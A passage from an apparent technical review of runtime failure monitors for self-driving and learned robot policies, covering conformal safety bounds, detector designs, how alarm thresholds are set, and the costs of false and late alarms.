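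Even past events can be uncertain if the monitor receives only images. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate scores from overhead images drawn from the self-driving company Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Their monitor subtracts a conformal allowance from each estimate and reports "safe" if the result is positive and "uncertain" otherwise.

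One rule held at 62 per cent of time steps, but the better of the two monitor designs could certify it at only 32.6 per cent. For that figure, the bound is guaranteed to be correct with 90 per cent probability at a randomly chosen step. Guaranteeing that the bound is correct at every step of a run requires a larger allowance for error, and with that allowance the monitor certified only 4.3 per cent of steps.

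The weaker guarantee is also easy to misread, because a bound that is correct at 90 per cent of all steps can be wrong at more than 10 per cent of the steps that the monitor calls safe. On this rule, 8.6 per cent of the "safe" verdicts were wrong. On a combination of this rule with two others, the design did slightly better but certified only 2.6 per cent of steps.

### Monitors for learned robot policies

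Many household and factory tasks have no STL formula, so the monitor looks for signs that the policy is failing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a system with two detectors. One checks whether the policy's successive plans contradict each other, and the other uses a vision-language model to assess whether the task is progressing. Neither needs examples of failures. However, their scores are not satisfaction functions. The first detector may not flag a policy that consistently drives too close to a person.

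Combining two detectors means trading off missed failures against false alarms. The system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if both of its detectors do, which reduces false alarms. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises one if either does, which catches more failures. Its tests covered six real-world tasks, with about 80 runs per policy.

Developers usually set the alarm threshold from successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets it at the highest alarm score in 19 such runs. This limits false alarms to 5 per cent of successful runs on average, but about one threshold in seven set this way will cause false alarms in more than 10 per cent. The method also puts no limit on missed failures, because it doesn't use failed runs to set the threshold.

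Tests on physical robots are often too small to confirm a low false-alarm rate. The surgical study used 20 further successful runs for each real-robot task. Even if none triggers an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

Detection time means little without the false-alarm rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can achieve a low detection time by raising the alarm immediately in every run.

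### What false and late alarms cost

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated whether acting on alarms is worth it. They used two policies that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. An alarm stopped the run, reset the scene and started another attempt. They measured all costs in resets and counted the time for a typical successful run as a tenth of a reset.

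One monitor raised an alarm when the robot arm had hardly moved for a while. With one of the policies, about 137 of every 1,000 runs failed, and the monitor caught 88 per cent of these failures. But the average alarm came at step 133 of 220, so stopping a failed run saved only 0.09 resets, or about 11 resets per 1,000 runs. A false alarm wasted about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to restart a task it would have completed. With 863 successful runs per 1,000, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent cancels the whole saving. The actual rate was 7.25 per cent, so the robot would have done better with no monitor. Even a monitor that recognised every failure at the first step would save nothing overall if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0 to 3.3 per cent.

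The thresholds also transferred badly to new runs. Developers had aimed for a false alarm rate of 5 per cent on successful runs, but one monitor based on the policy's internal signals averaged 26.5 per cent.

Late alarms limit what the robot can still do. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulation at regular intervals and restarted it many times from each point. Only 14 of 66 failed runs included any point from which the policy, left to continue, had at least an even chance of success. The last such point typically came at step 44, long before the average alarm. A simple recovery routine, in which the arm paused, released the object if necessary and drew back, raised the number of recoverable runs to 34. Using this routine instead of a reset made alarms much less disruptive, but for these two policies no monitor was clearly better than none.

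These results depend on how often the policy fails and how serious each failure is. In tests with a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34 per cent of runs, one monitor did reduce the overall loss. All the failures in the study were timeouts, which waste time but cause no damage. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and an alarm came early enough to prevent it, the first monitor would be worth using at a false-alarm rate of up to about 11 per cent, so its actual rate of 7.25 per cent would be acceptable. For a robot that could injure someone, an even higher rate would be acceptable, but only if the alarm came while there was still time to stop.
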